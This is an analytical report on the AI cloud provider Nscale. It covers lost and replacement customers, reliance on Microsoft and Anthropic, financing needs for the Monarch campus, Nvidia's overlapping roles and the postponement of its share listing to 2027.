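Nscale has lost planned customers before, and in most cases it found others quickly. In July 2025, Aker and Nscale announced plans for a Norwegian project with OpenAI as the anchor customer, according to Bloomberg Law. Two months later, Nscale, OpenAI and Nvidia announced Stargate UK. OpenAI left both projects in April 2026, 李 reported. Microsoft then took over the Norwegian project, and Google planned to take OpenAI's place in Britain.

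Todorova, in an article for the investment fund provider Leverage Shares, writes that OpenAI paused Stargate UK, rather than leaving it, because of high energy costs and regulatory uncertainty. She concludes that "contracted demand is not necessarily guaranteed demand". Her conclusion is reasonable, but Stargate UK is a poor example. OpenAI had said only that it would explore renting up to 8,000 chips there at first. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever signed a binding contract for either project, so its departure does not show how easily a customer with a signed contract can leave.

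The Next Web reported in *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026) that Microsoft also withdrew from its letter of intent for Monarch during the summer, before Anthropic signed, and that Google had turned down the capacity Anthropic took.

| Project | Customer that left | Earlier commitment | Replacement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik | OpenAI, April 2026 | Announced as anchor customer | Microsoft, which ordered over 30,000 Vera Rubin chips | No grid delay reported |
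| Stargate UK | OpenAI, April 2026 | Plan to explore renting chips | Google, reported as planning to step in | Available but expensive, by OpenAI's account |
| Monarch | Microsoft, summer 2026 | Non-binding letter of intent for 1.35 GW | Anthropic, which signed for 0.46 GW | On-site plant due in 2028 |
| Loughton | Microsoft, by October 2026 | Agreement of uncertain type | None announced | Grid connection due in the 2030s |

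The record shows strong demand for sites with a believable date for power, but weak early commitments from customers. A large AI company can announce several projects, sign for the ones that suit it and drop the others, because other buyers want the same capacity. Narvik benefited from that demand because construction was already under way when OpenAI left.

The Google replacement is weaker evidence. Chinese reports on the S-1 described it as a plan in September, and Google does not appear to have announced a signed contract. Another customer could also accept high energy costs more easily than a lack of electricity. Google may value British capacity more than OpenAI did, or may be able to pay more for it.

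Nscale has nothing comparable to sell at Loughton. A new customer would have to wait for the same grid connection as Microsoft, or rely on fuel cells that Nscale has not ordered yet. It would also have to commit now to chips that Nscale might install four or more years later. Nscale could still find a customer for the 2030s, but that customer would probably choose a different chip and negotiate a new price.

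Anthropic's known termination rights at Monarch apply if Nscale fails on financing, delivery or service, but not if Anthropic changes its mind. Another company might well take Anthropic's place if it lost interest in a campus that was on schedule. If Anthropic left because Nscale had failed, however, a replacement customer would face the same failure. A delay of a few months might not deter other buyers, but if Nscale could not finance the power plant or obtain its air permit, the campus would be as hard to sell as Loughton.

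The pool of possible replacements is also small because few companies can rent hundreds of megawatts. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic account for every departure and replacement in the table. When Microsoft replaced OpenAI in Norway, Nscale kept the project but became more dependent on an existing customer. All the replacements happened while AI companies were competing hard for capacity, so they are weak evidence of how quickly Nscale could find a new customer if several of these companies cut their spending at once.

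### CoreWeave and Nebius

Nscale's dependence on a few customers is normal for a neocloud. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft and Meta together accounted for about half of Nebius's annual sales, according to a March 2026 Bloomberg estimate that 李 cited. Both companies are already publicly listed.

| Company | Measure | Largest customers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
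| Nscale | Revenue, 2025 | Microsoft | About 73% |
| Nscale | Revenue, first half of 2026 | One unnamed customer | 52% |
| Nscale | Contract value, August 2026 | Anthropic and Microsoft | 43% and 42% |
| CoreWeave | Revenue, 2025 | Microsoft | About 67% |
| Nebius | Annual sales, estimated in March 2026 | Microsoft and Meta | About 50% combined |

Nscale looks about as concentrated as CoreWeave by share of revenue, but more concentrated by contract value. CoreWeave reported in November 2025 that no customer made up more than about 35% of its backlog, the revenue it still expected from signed contracts, down from about 85% at the start of that year. Nscale has two customers that each exceed that share of its total contract value (TCV). But CoreWeave's figure is a year old, and backlog is not the same measure as TCV.

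The amount of capacity already running matters more. Microsoft paid CoreWeave about $3.4 billion in 2025, 67% of CoreWeave's revenue, for working data centers. The main danger for CoreWeave is that Microsoft will not renew, or will want a lower price. If Microsoft left, CoreWeave would still have buildings, power and chips to offer someone else. Nscale's largest customer paid it about $73 million in the first half of 2026, and most of the capacity that Microsoft and Anthropic have ordered from Nscale does not exist yet.

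A neocloud can quickly become less dependent on one customer, as CoreWeave did with its backlog, and Nscale's contract with Anthropic had a similar effect. But Nscale, CoreWeave and Nebius all rely heavily on Microsoft. If Microsoft rented less computing power from outside companies, all three could be looking for new customers at the same time, and Nscale would be competing with rivals whose data centers were already running.

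## Paying for the sites before revenue arrives

Nscale has to pay for engines, buildings and chips before customers pay to use them. In November 2026 it still had to raise at least $30 billion for the part of the Monarch campus that Anthropic has ordered. Anthropic can terminate its contract if the financing fails, so delivery depends on raising that money as much as on the gas pipeline or the air permit.

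### Why lenders and customers wait for each other

Lenders, customers and equipment makers each have a good reason to let someone else commit first. A lender to a data center expects to be repaid from the customer's payments, so it usually wants a signed contract before it releases much money. It also wants a believable date for power, because the chips can't earn revenue without electricity. The customer doesn't want to depend on a site that may never get its financing, and equipment makers want deposits before they reserve factory time.

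Developers usually get around this by negotiating the agreements at the same time and making each conditional on the others. At Monarch, Nscale has a contract with Anthropic to show lenders, but the lenders know Anthropic could leave if the financing takes too long.

Suppose Monarch's air permit came six months late. Lenders might withhold the money for the engines until Nscale had the permit, and the manufacturer might give Nscale's place in the queue to another buyer. The campus would then still have no power when the permit arrived. If Nscale missed a milestone as a result and Anthropic left, the lenders would lose the contract backing their loans.

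Nscale may already have to pay for Loughton before the site brings in revenue. Fuel cells could supply power while the grid connection is delayed, but Nscale would have to pay for them, and it no longer has a customer there whose contract it could borrow against.

Trouble at one site can also reduce the money available for another. The obstacles that 东方财富网 reported in Britain and Norway contributed to the postponement of the share sale, which delayed cash that Nscale could have used in West Virginia.

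### Losses, debt and the $30 billion

The main figures come from two versions of the S-1 and describe different dates.

| Figure | Amount | Date or period | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss | $1.02bn | Six months to 30 June 2026 | 18 September |
| Net loss, preliminary | $1.69bn | Nine months to 30 September 2026 | 12 November |
| Total debt, preliminary | $5.5bn | 30 September 2026 | 12 November |
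| Still to raise for Anthropic's capacity | At least $30bn | November 2026 | 12 November |
| Binding commitments for that money | None | September 2026 | 18 September |

Nscale lost about $670 million in the third quarter. Rijo reported that running its services in the first half cost $189.6 million before depreciation, $49 million more than its revenue. Nscale was probably already paying for staff and space at sites that had barely begun to bring in revenue.

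Nscale's net loss is a poor guide to how much cash it needs. The cost of services and $51.3 million of spending on product and technology account for only about $100 million of the first-half loss. The rest would include depreciation, administration and interest, and perhaps changes in the recorded value of warrants and similar instruments, which use no cash. But spending on a new building or a batch of chips hardly affects the net loss at first, because accountants spread the cost over the years of use.

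Debt shows the construction spending more clearly. It rose from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $137.4 million at the end of June 2026, and then 40-fold in three months to $5.5 billion by the end of September, according to Dina.

In November, Nscale withdrew an earlier statement that its resources would last at least 12 months and disclosed that it would need more money in 2027, 东方财富网 reported. Justin Osofsky, the chief operating officer, slowed hiring until the company could list its shares.

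The $30 billion for Monarch is more than five times the debt Nscale had in September, and ten times the most it was reported to be seeking from the share sale. It also looks high next to Nscale's planned investment of more than $69 billion in the campus, which works out to about $23 billion for each of the three buildings. Anthropic needs only one. The difference might cover interest during construction, or roads, pipes and electrical equipment that the first building needs but all three will share.

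Anthropic's payments may leave little after covering the $30 billion. Nscale's illustrative figures for investors showed adjusted earnings of about 75% of revenue. At that margin, the $44.6 billion contract would produce about $33.5 billion in adjusted earnings over six years. Adjusted earnings usually exclude interest and the cost of equipment, so only $3.5 billion would remain for interest after Nscale recovered the $30 billion. Monarch's margin could be higher because gas is a small expense, and the power plant and buildings should still be useful after six years. But lenders who want full repayment from this contract alone would probably ask Nscale to put in a lot of shareholders' money first.

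### Where the money has come from so far

Between September 2025 and September 2026, Nscale arranged about $12.8 billion, much of it in loans it could draw on only gradually.

| Date | Type | Amount | Main providers or arrangers | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Shares | $1.1bn | Aker and others | Whole company |
| October 2025 | Agreement for future shares | $433m | Blue Owl, Dell, Nvidia, Nokia and others | Whole company |
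| February 2026 | Loan secured on chips | $1.4bn | PIMCO, Blue Owl, LuminArx | Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK |
| March 2026 | Shares | $2bn | Aker, 8090 Industries and others | Whole company |
| May 2026 | Project loan | $790m | Four banks and Norway's export finance agency | Narvik |
| July 2026 | Revolving credit | $900m | 12 banks | Whole company |
| August 2026 | Two loans, mainly for chips | Up to $3.05bn | J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs | Texas and North Carolina |
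| September 2026 | Convertible notes or shares | About $3.1bn | Nvidia and others | Whole company |

The total may count the $433 million twice. Nscale (2025) announced it in October 2025 as an advance on its next share issue, and may have included it in the $2 billion round in March 2026.

The loans for chips are delayed-draw term loans, which let Nscale borrow in stages, up to a set maximum, as it buys equipment and meets the lenders' conditions. Nscale said the $1.4 billion February loan was for clusters whose customers had "executed contracts", with some extra for projects still in the pipeline. If Nscale stops paying, the lenders can take the chips. At the end of June, Nscale's total debt was only about a tenth of the size of the February loan, so it had drawn very little of it.

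The revolving credit is more like an overdraft, in that Nscale can draw, repay and redraw it. *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as flexible funding for the construction program. Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* contrasted it with the February and Narvik loans, which are for specific equipment or a specific site.

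On 31 August, Nscale (2026) announced loans of up to $1.85 billion for Ward County, Texas, which includes the Barstow site, and up to $1.2 billion for a leased site at Madison, North Carolina. Both loans have investment-grade ratings, meaning that the rating agencies consider a default unlikely, even though Nscale lost more than $1 billion in six months. The Texas loan probably earned its rating mainly because of Microsoft, whose contract provides the income and whose credit rating is the highest possible. The Texas borrower is also a separate subsidiary, which can keep the project's income apart from the rest of Nscale.

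The Texas loan can't cover all of the chips. It provides $6.7 million per megawatt for about 275 megawatts, while the Madison loan provides $30 million per megawatt for 40 megawatts. The plans for Monarch imply that chips and related equipment cost about $35 million per megawatt. Even if the Texas equipment is cheaper, Nscale must be getting most of the money for it elsewhere.

Some of the money may come from customers. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes Nscale as using customer prepayments as well as delayed-draw loans, but doesn't identify the customers. *What the Price Believes* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the S-1, puts the customer cash still to come at $19.2 billion, or about 19% of the $103.4 billion. If this cash is prepayments, the share is close to the 20% that Microsoft agreed to prepay IREN. Prepayments would greatly reduce Nscale's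 borrowing, but customers often make them in stages, so a project delay could also delay the cash.

The Madison site, which its owner WhiteFiber calls NC-1, is a small example of the problem. In early November, work on the switchgear had interrupted WhiteFiber's billing for the first 20 megawatts, according to Second Order by TKN. Nscale may not have owed rent during the interruption, but it would still have owed interest on any money it had borrowed for chips there.

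None of the loans in the table is for Monarch. Nscale could fund Monarch with money from its shares, convertible notes and revolving credit, but its other sites need that money too. In July, Nscale also agreed to buy the software company Anyscale for $1.65 billion.

Borrowing was difficult for the whole sector in the autumn. In October, Second Order by TKN reported that Nebius had taken a $3.5 billion loan for 364 days, with an interest margin that rises every 90 days, while the market for riskier long-term bonds was on hold ahead of the US midterm elections. Crusoe had borrowed against gas generators, and Nscale might be able to borrow against Monarch's engines, although they are only a small part of the cost.

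### The September financing and Nvidia's roles

On 15 September, three days before it filed the S-1, Nscale agreed to sell investors $2.1 billion of unsecured convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. It agreed to sell Nvidia another $1 billion of notes or non-voting shares in a deal due to close on 16 November, according to 杨 (2026), in *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*. The noteholders have no claim on particular chips or buildings, so Nscale can spend the money where secured lenders will not yet lend.

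In return for that freedom, Nscale gives noteholders a discount on its shares. The Next Web reported that the discount would be at least 10% of the listing price. It would shrink as the company's valuation rose toward $30 billion and stay fixed above that. At a 15% discount, $3.1 billion of notes would become shares worth about $3.6 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders. The notes remain debt until they become shares, so the postponed listing could make it harder for Nscale to borrow more.

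Nvidia's part in the financing was larger than the first filing showed. The amended S-1 put it at $2 billion, Dina reported, citing Bloomberg. The two filings are consistent if Nvidia was also buying about $1 billion of the notes meant for investors. In that case, everyone else provided only about $1.1 billion, so the financing is much weaker evidence of outside confidence in Nscale than its size suggests.

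Nvidia already owned more than 5% of Nscale, through warrants it received in the 2025 funding round. It also supplies Nscale's chips, rents computing power from it and supports about $860 million of its lease obligations. Such support usually means Nvidia would pay the rent if Nscale could not. A landlord may need that promise because it has to borrow to pay for the building, and its lenders will ask whether a young company with large losses can pay rent for many years.

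One objection to Nvidia's funding of Nscale is that it is circular. Nvidia provides cash, Nscale spends some of it on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia records a sale. Both companies appear to be growing, but neither the investment nor the order is independent evidence of demand for the computing power. Nvidia also has conflicting interests, because as a supplier it gains when Nscale buys more chips, but as a lender it may prefer Nscale to slow down.

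I think the greater danger for Nscale is that several kinds of support could fail together.

If demand for AI computing fell, Nscale's chips would lose resale value just as Nvidia's sales were falling and Nvidia had less reason to invest. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent similarly lost both loans and customers around 2001, when the young phone companies they had lent to failed.

There is still a good case for the arrangement. Nvidia has far more cash than Nscale and knows the market for its chips better than most banks do. Its support can get a building started that a landlord could not otherwise finance, and Google does the same for the neocloud Fluidstack by backing its leases. Most of Nscale's contracted revenue is also due from Microsoft and Anthropic, not from Nvidia, so the circle is not closed. (Anthropic is not wholly independent, because Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest up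 to $10 billion in it.)

A strong backer doesn't guarantee the rest of the money. TensorWave, another neocloud, has a $6.5 billion lease in Texas that relies on the credit of the chipmaker AMD, but in late October construction of the building was still unfunded, according to Second Order by TKN. Nvidia's $860 million of lease support is small next to the $30 billion that Monarch needs.

Nvidia could also become less generous. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day Nscale filed the amended S-1. Dina cited a report by The Information that investors and founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals, and that its arrangements with Nscale and Firmus depended on it keeping up its pace. Nscale has no right to priority deliveries or better prices from Nvidia. 李 reported that Redburn, a research firm owned by Rothschild & Co, said revenue growth at such companies generally depends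 closely on their access to financing.

### Illustration: a 12-month delay at Monarch

This example assumes that Anthropic's building opens 12 months late, but Anthropic stays and its six-year term is not shortened. It also assumes that Nscale has borrowed half of the $30 billion when the delay begins and pays 9% interest a year. There is no published interest rate for Monarch, but CoreWeave agreed to pay 9% and 9.25% on bonds it sold in 2025.

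| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue deferred | $44.6bn ÷ 6 years | $7.4bn |
| Amount borrowed | 50% of $30bn | $15bn |
| Extra interest | 9% of $15bn for one year | $1.35bn |

Nscale would eventually receive the $7.4 billion, because Anthropic's payments would end a year later than planned. It would not recover the $1.35 billion of interest, which comes to about $113 million a month, twice the company's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

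The cost of a delay depends heavily on when it happens. If a late air permit stopped the project after Nscale had borrowed only 10% of the money, a year's interest would be $270 million. If the gas pipeline was late and Nscale had already borrowed 90% to install the chips, the year's interest would be about $2.4 billion, and the chips would be a year older before they earned anything. Delayed-draw loans help with an early delay, since Nscale need not borrow for chips it has not bought, but they help little once it has borrowed the money to install them.

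## What investors and analysts said, and the postponed listing

Nscale hoped to raise about $3 billion by selling shares in 2026, at a valuation of up to $35 billion. In October some investors suggested a valuation of roughly half that, and by December the company had moved the sale to 2027. Press reports attributed the postponement to weaker confidence in AI infrastructure and to obstacles at Nscale's sites in Britain and Norway.

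### The valuation

The Financial Times reported the $35 billion figure in September, according to 李. Bloomberg later put Nscale's target at about $30 billion. On 19 October, the day after news of Microsoft's exit from Loughton, 张's *AI数据中心泡沫将近？* cited a Bloomberg report that a group of investors thought $16 billion to $19 billion was more likely to attract buyers.

In a short report the same day, 李 wrote that the investors had the failure of Firmus's listing in mind. They had probably settled on their range before they heard about Microsoft's departure, although press reports since July had warned that Loughton's grid connection would not be ready by the planned opening.

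The table divides each valuation by Nscale's annualized revenue, first at the rate for the first half of 2026 and then at the higher third-quarter rate.

| Valuation | Origin | Multiple of revenue, first-half rate | Multiple of revenue, third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14.6bn | Funding round, March 2026 | 52 | 22 |
| $16–19bn | Investors, October 2026 | 57–68 | 24–28 |
| About $30bn | Nscale's target, according to Bloomberg | 107 | 45 |
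| Up to $35bn | Nscale's target, according to the Financial Times | 124 | 52 |

The investors' range was still 10% to 30%, or $1.4 billion to $4.4 billion, above the March valuation, but Nscale's contract total had grown by about $65 billion between the end of 2025 and August 2026. The comparison is rough because shares across the sector had fallen sharply by October, but it suggests that the investors gave little credit for services Nscale had yet to deliver.

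Doubts about the price predate Microsoft's exit. In late September, The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026) reported that $35 billion looked heroic to FT Alphaville, the Financial Times' markets blog, for a company valued at $14.6 billion six months earlier. FT Alphaville called the listing "a multibillion-dollar bet that investor enthusiasm for computing infrastructure projects will endure".

A low listing price would also dilute Nscale's existing shareholders more, because the convertible notes it sold in September would convert into a larger stake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*, put the final size of that financing at $3.36 billion, apparently including Nvidia's part. That is 11% of a $30 billion valuation, but 19% of a $17.5 billion one. The noteholders' discount on the shares also widens as the valuation falls. Nscale therefore had good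 reason to wait for a better price.

### Grid power and permits

In August, before Microsoft left, Data Centre Review pointed out that money alone could not speed up every Nscale project, and gave Loughton's late grid connection as an example. That point still holds, because a successful share sale in October would not have sped up the London network upgrade.

Wheatley, a journalist, called Microsoft's exit a "massive setback" for the listing and described the Loughton deal as critical. This was Wheatley's inference, not an investor's view, and "critical" seems too strong for a site that probably accounted for at most 3% of the contract total. Wheatley also wrote that Microsoft's other projects with Nscale were still believed to be on track.

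Goldman Sachs' credit team published a report on the sector the weekend the news broke. According to 张, it listed data center lenders' main concerns as construction risk, refinancing, tenant guarantees, power supply and permits. The average price of a sample of high-yield data center bonds had fallen from $101.50 in June to $94.70 in October. Goldman's team thought capital was still available, but that investors had become more selective and favored companies that could pay for their own growth over those that constantly needed new financing.

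Goldman's team was describing the whole market. 张 applied its warning to Loughton and said the grid delay caused Microsoft's exit, which neither Microsoft nor Nscale has confirmed. The warning applies more directly to the Monarch campus in West Virginia, which still lacked its financing, its power plant and a final air permit at the start of December. Goldman gave the warning even though it is one of the three banks leading Nscale's share sale.

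### Unfinished sites

In its September article on Nscale's unbuilt data centers, The Information called the company "puny" and relatively new to the business.

Todorova had made a similar argument when the contract total was still $51 billion, under a heading that said the headline number was bigger than the actual business. She called Nscale's growth opportunity compelling and saw its new directors as a sign of institutional confidence, but asked whether the share price would compensate investors enough for the risks. Her publisher, Leverage Shares, sells investment products, so it has an interest in attracting traders to the stock, but no obvious interest in whether the price is high or low.

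After Microsoft's exit, 张 pointed out that, according to the S-1, 48 of the 55 megawatts Nscale had running were in leased colocation space. That leaves 7 megawatts in its own buildings, close to the 6.4 megawatts reported at Glomfjord. When Nscale filed, investors could therefore probably judge its ability to build a data center itself only by that small, late site.

### Dependence on two customers and on borrowing

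Rothschild & Co's Redburn made the best-reasoned criticism before the exit. It traced neoclouds' dependence on financing to their high lease costs as well as their debt, according to 李. A neocloud owes rent whether or not its customers are paying, and data center leases often run longer than the customer contracts that are supposed to cover them. A neocloud that lost a large customer could be left paying rent on an empty hall. Redburn was writing about the sector and did not predict that Nscale would fail.

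Several warnings that 张 collected after the exit also concern the wider sector. The research company Gartner predicted that more than 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently by 2030. Some of their customers' contracts could continue, because the prediction would also cover neoclouds that larger companies buy.

Credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, were priced as if CoreWeave had about a 63% chance of defaulting within five years. Such figures tend to overstate the risk because sellers of the insurance charge extra for bearing it. But CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 were yielding 15%, a rate a similar borrower might actually have to pay. If Nscale paid 15% instead of 9% on $15 billion of borrowing, a 12-month delay at Monarch would add $2.25 billion in interest instead of $1.35 billion. Loans backed by the Anthropic contract should be cheaper than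 unsecured bonds, at least while lenders believe Anthropic will stay.

张 noted that Microsoft had turned down a $3 billion cloud contract with Oracle in June, and argued that even the richest buyers were becoming more selective about rented computing power. But in April Microsoft had ordered more chips from Nscale at Narvik. 张 also wrote that Anthropic could leave its contract without further obligations. According to other accounts, Anthropic can leave only if financing, delivery or service fails, so this probably means that it would owe nothing if it left for one of those reasons, not that it can leave whenever it likes.

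Reports conflict on who Nscale's main customer has been. 张 cited a Financial Times report that Nscale had played down its relationship with ByteDance, which provided almost three-quarters of its sales "last year". Other reports attribute 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue to Microsoft. They can't both be right if they refer to the same year. If ByteDance was the main customer in 2025, Nscale has less experience of serving Microsoft than its revenue seemed to show, and it depended that year on a customer that its S-1 reportedly does not mention.

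### The case for Nscale

The best argument for Nscale is that computing power is scarce and its customers keep buying it. 华尔街见闻, the site that published 李's report, put Anthropic's computing commitments at $517 billion over 11 months and said they still trailed OpenAI's. Nscale's contract is about 9% of that $517 billion. When customers left Nscale's projects in Norway and West Virginia, other customers replaced them within months.

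Investors and lenders also put a lot of money into the company during 2026, and some had examined particular sites. ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea, SEB and Norway's export credit agency agreed to lend $790 million to the Narvik project, and the loan depends on the project being finished and earning money. The loan is better evidence about delivery than most of the company's share sales, although it concerns a site with a Norwegian power supply and Microsoft as the tenant.

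The September financing is weaker support for a $30 billion valuation. The American hedge fund Third Point led it, and Stanciuc reported that it fell only slightly short of the $3.5 billion Nscale wanted. But according to the amended S-1, Nvidia provided $2 billion, which leaves about $1.4 billion from everyone else. The notes convert at a discount to the listing price, so the buyers were betting that Nscale would survive and go public, and did not need to believe it was worth $30 billion.

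People close to Nscale have praised it strongly. In March, as Nscale took over its joint venture with Aker, Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, expressed "full confidence in Nscale's ability to deliver responsibly in Norway" in Nscale's funding announcement. Aker knows the Norwegian sites well, but it is also a large shareholder, and Eriksen was speaking before the problems at Glomfjord became public. Sheryl Sandberg, who sits on Nscale's board, has compared Nscale and its chief executive, Josh Payne, with early Facebook, according to The Next Web. The comparison is weak evidence that Nscale can deliver, because Facebook did not have to build new power supply before it could add users.

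Payne argues that Nscale can deliver faster than companies that depend on others because it controls every stage, from power to software. Monarch will test this claim directly, but Loughton is a poor test because Nscale did not control the grid connection there.

Nscale responded publicly to Microsoft's exit by saying that the London grid problem did not affect its other contracts, which is true as far as their power supply is concerned. It also sent staff a memo responding to the doubts, which the press reported on in late October. Payne has said that the company has enough capital to stay private.

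The amended S-1 casts doubt on that last statement. In it, Nscale wrote that "we will require additional capital to fund our business", as Dina reported, and withdrew its earlier statement that its resources would last at least 12 months. Payne may have meant that Nscale could keep operating and raise the rest privately. That is possible, since the company has raised all its money so far without a listing. But private investors and lenders would have to provide $30 billion for Anthropic's capacity alone, more than twice what Nscale arranged from all sources in the year to September.

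For investors worried about delivery, the increase in Nscale's active contracts from $2.6 billion to $6.4 billion between the two filings is more convincing than any statement of confidence.

### How the sale moved to 2027

US rules require a company to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts a roadshow, the meetings where it presents its shares to investors. Nscale published on 18 September, so it could have started in early October, and Dina reported that the sale might take place that month. By 19 October the roadshow had not begun. Nscale was still answering the Securities and Exchange Commission's comments on the S-1, 张 reported. This is a normal part of a listing, but it left Nscale waiting while the market got worse.

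Several related companies ran into difficulty in the same weeks. SoftBank's SB Energy postponed its listing after investors balked at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Firmus cut its price by 25% and then withdrew. Vitro, a subsidiary of the Philippine telecom company PLDT, and Blackstone's AirTrunk both postponed sales of data center property trusts to 2027. 张 counted Nscale as the fifth such setback in less than a month. None of the other four was connected to Loughton, so Nscale would probably have struggled to get the price it wanted in October even if Microsoft had stayed.

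Nscale could have gone ahead with a smaller share sale. Data Centre Review noted that CoreWeave cut the size and price of its listing in March 2025 and raised about $1.5 billion. But CoreWeave already had many data centers running at the time.

According to Dobler's *Nscale prüft eine Verschiebung des Börsengangs auf 2027* (2026), The Telegraph reported on 10 November that Nscale was considering delaying its listing to 2027. The next day, 界面's *英国AI云服务商Nscale据报考虑推迟350亿美元IPO* (2026) reported that executives were considering pausing preparations. Nscale still filed its amended S-1 on 12 November, which suggests that it wanted to delay the sale rather than abandon it. It also slowed hiring that month until it could list, which saves cash but could make delivery harder if the slowdown reaches the teams that build and test the sites.

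Bloomberg reported on 3 December that the sale had moved to 2027. According to 东方财富网, Nscale was considering the first quarter, most likely March, but people familiar with the plans said the date could still change or even move earlier.

Nscale can wait for market sentiment to improve if that was the main reason for the postponement, but if investors were worried about its sites, the company has to show progress there, and better markets may not be enough. 东方财富网 reported both reasons without ranking them. The evidence for weak sentiment is stronger, because other listings failed and investors cited Firmus when they suggested a lower price.

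No published report appears to tie the postponement directly to Loughton. 东方财富网 referred to construction obstacles at data centers in Britain, Norway and elsewhere, probably including Loughton in Britain and Glomfjord in Norway. Microsoft's exit may have made investors doubt Nscale's other delivery dates, or it may have been one more piece of bad news in a month when demand for shares was already weak.

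Waiting until March would give investors more information. A company listing then generally has to include audited accounts for the previous year, so investors would see Nscale's full results for 2026. They may also know by then whether Monarch has its air permit and whether the first building at Narvik is running.

### Illustration: discounting the contracts for delivery risk

An investor can account for delivery risk by multiplying the value of each group of contracts by its estimated chance of success. The probabilities below are invented to show the method. No analyst has published such figures for Nscale.

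The contract values are as of 31 August 2026. To avoid double counting, the example assumes that $1.5 billion of Microsoft's $43.8 billion was already active. That is roughly the value of Microsoft's first order at Sines in Portugal.

| Contracts | Contract value | Assumed chance of delivery | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | $2.6bn | 95% | $2.5bn |
| Microsoft, not yet running | $42.3bn | 75% | $31.7bn |
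| Anthropic | $44.6bn | 50% | $22.3bn |
| Other customers, not yet running | $13.9bn | 60% | $8.3bn |
| Total | $103.4bn | | $64.8bn |

The active contracts get the highest figure because the chips are already working, and only a long failure or a customer's financial trouble would stop the payments. Microsoft's sites still need construction and chips, but no one has reported a grid delay at the main ones. Anthropic's contract gets the lowest figure because Nscale still has to finance the campus, obtain the air permit and build the power plant.

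The total depends most on the probability assigned to the Anthropic contract, with each change of ten percentage points moving it by about $4.5 billion. Losing Loughton, at the earlier estimate of $2.8 billion, would reduce the total by about as much as a six-point fall in the chance that Monarch succeeds. Microsoft's exit could therefore matter more than the size of the site suggests if it makes investors slightly less confident about the rest of Nscale's contracts.

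The $64.8 billion doesn't measure the company's value, because much of the money would arrive years from now and Nscale must pay for chips, buildings and interest from it. If Anthropic paid evenly over six years from mid-2028, an investor who wanted a 12% annual return would value the $22.3 billion expected from Anthropic at about $13.4 billion at the end of 2026. On Nscale's own illustrative margins, the Anthropic contract would leave little after costs even if nothing went wrong. That may explain why investors offered so little for $65 billion of new contracts.

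The method also doesn't show how uneven the results could be. Anthropic's contract is more likely to bring in nearly all of its value, or almost none, than the $22.3 billion in the table. The risks are linked, because a fall in demand for AI computing could both make Monarch harder to finance and give Microsoft a reason to drop its late sites.
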